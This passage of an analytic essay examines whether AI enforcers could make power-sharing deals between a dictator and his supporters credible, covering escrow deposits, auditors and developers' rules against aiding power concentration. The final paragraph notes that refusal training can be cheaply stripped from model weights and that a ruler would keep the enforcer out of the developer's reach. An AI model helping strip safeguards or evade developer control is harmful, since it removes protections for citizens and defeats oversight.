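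A deposit can also become too small to deter a ruler as the gain from breaking his promise grows, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the power shift problem. A deposit of 60 might stop him from breaking a promise worth 50. But if AI made the economy ten times as large and he owed his supporters the same share of revenue, he would gain 500 by breaking the promise.

The parties could increase the deposit as the economy grew. *Demonstrating Restraint* also suggests keeping AI chips in another country, where their owner could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if he broke his word. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed a breach, so a ruler who wanted to keep them would have to seize them at the same time as he attacked his supporters.

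The ruler might also sincerely mean to keep the bargain today and change his mind when he could have unlimited power. His supporters can't learn much about his intentions from an expensive show of goodwill, such as a grand new building for their council. A ruler who planned to cheat them later would have at least as much reason to pay for it as an honest one, because he would gain even more by preventing a coup now.

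### When the opportunity closes

If the supporters' chance of winning falls to 20 percent and stays there, the ruler can keep the peace by paying them 1.6 a year, so he has no reason to sign an agreement that gives them 5.

Financiers might keep their influence longer than generals, because they can punish a ruler by moving their money abroad. Meng and colleagues write that many medieval European monarchs granted parliamentary representation in return for trade taxes, partly because merchants could easily hide their wealth. A financier whose wealth is invested in a data centre would find it harder to move.

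Both sides might therefore sign during the middle stage, but that stage could be very short. Much of an enforcer's work is checking records and judging disputes, and AI will probably be able to do this before robots can replace a garrison, which favours a deal. But the supporters also need a way to check the enforcer's loyalty, and they might not get one before the ruler stops needing them.

An auditor that could see military purchases might help the generals sooner. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a rival can deter a military build-up in advance if it can see all of it. Generals who saw an order for robot guards could likewise threaten a coup before the robots arrived, so the ruler might not order them. This would work less well if the ruler could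 turn civilian robots into guards with a software update.

### Peace at the top, and a longer dictatorship

The revenue in these examples comes largely from people who have no part in the bargain. They could benefit if the bargain prevented a civil war. Powell cites Fearon's finding that a quarter of civil wars last at least ten years and a tenth last more than 25. But these outsiders could also lose if the same bargain kept a dictatorship in power.

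Mexico experienced both effects. Each president stepped down after one term and chose his successor. This ended violent struggles over who would rule next, but the same party held the presidency until 2000.

I use invented numbers here to illustrate what might be at stake. Suppose insiders have an 8 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler each year. A quarter of these overthrows lead to a freer government, and a tenth start a civil war. Popular pressure brings a freer government in another 1 percent of years. A device that prevented every overthrow would change the prospects over 30 years as follows.

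| Outcome within 30 years | Without the device | With the device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A freer government | 60% | 26% |
| A civil war before a freer government | 14% | 0% |

The calculation ignores any effect of a civil war on the later chances. Whether ordinary people would be better off depends on how deadly the war would be and how badly the dictatorship treats them. The device would do more good in a country where coups usually start wars than in one where they usually lead to elections.

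Evidence on elite bargains is mixed. Boix and Svolik found that dictators with legislatures last longer, but according to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025), there is limited evidence that legislatures stabilise autocracies by making power-sharing credible. Research on postcolonial Africa is also divided. As Meng and colleagues explain, Philip Roessler expects sharing power to cause conflict, because rulers' promises remain weak and rivals inside the government can stage coups. Meng expects it to bring stability, because some concessions do stop rulers from taking everything.

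If Roessler is right, an enforcer that made a coup less likely could help people outside the original bargain. A ruler could more safely bring excluded ethnic groups into his government, which would reduce the risk of a civil war. But he could also use the enforcer to unite a narrow elite against everyone else. Paine gives Malaysia and South Africa as cases where threats from the masses held dictatorships together.

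Protesters may need a general to change sides, and a device that automatically punished disloyal generals would make that less likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments can enable extortion and prevent recourse when the stakes are high. For example, a ruler and his generals might bind themselves to use force against any large protest and then be unable to back down.

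The agreement could instead forbid attacks on civilians, but the ruler and his generals have little reason to include such a term. An AI company could insist on one before supplying the model.

### What AI developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says they should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to undermine human autonomy or erode "participation in civic processes". These principles apply to every deployment, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

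Secretly tracking dissidents for a dictator would clearly break these rules. Watching 200 ministers and generals is a less clear case. It isn't mass surveillance, but it could be persecution if the ruler used the results to purge them. Using an AI auditor to tell ministers how much revenue had come in would look like ordinary accounting.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive went further, promising in *Our principles* that the company would resist AI's potential to consolidate power "in the hands of the few" (Altman, 2026). This is one of the company's aims, and it doesn't specify which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. A model that follows this approach might help build an escrow for a dictator unless the project broke a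 more specific rule.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping a ruler build an army loyal only to him would probably violate the rule.

An AI enforcer is a harder case because it would take some power away from the ruler but might also protect him and nine supporters from millions of citizens who never chose them. Whether this concentrates power depends on whether one compares it with the ruler governing alone or with a government that answers to the public. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that many parts of Claude's constitution are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new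 constitution in latest article*). *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that the document's constitutional language risks obscuring who has the power to shape the model and who is accountable for it.

According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic's constitution also doesn't govern the models the company supplies to the US Department of Defense. A government buying a specialised model for its army might therefore get one with different rules.

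Even an AI trained to refuse clearly might stop refusing once it is handed over. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. A ruler and his supporters would want the enforcer on machines the developer couldn't reach, so that the developer couldn't control it. But then the developer couldn't stop them from removing the enforcer's protections for everyone else.
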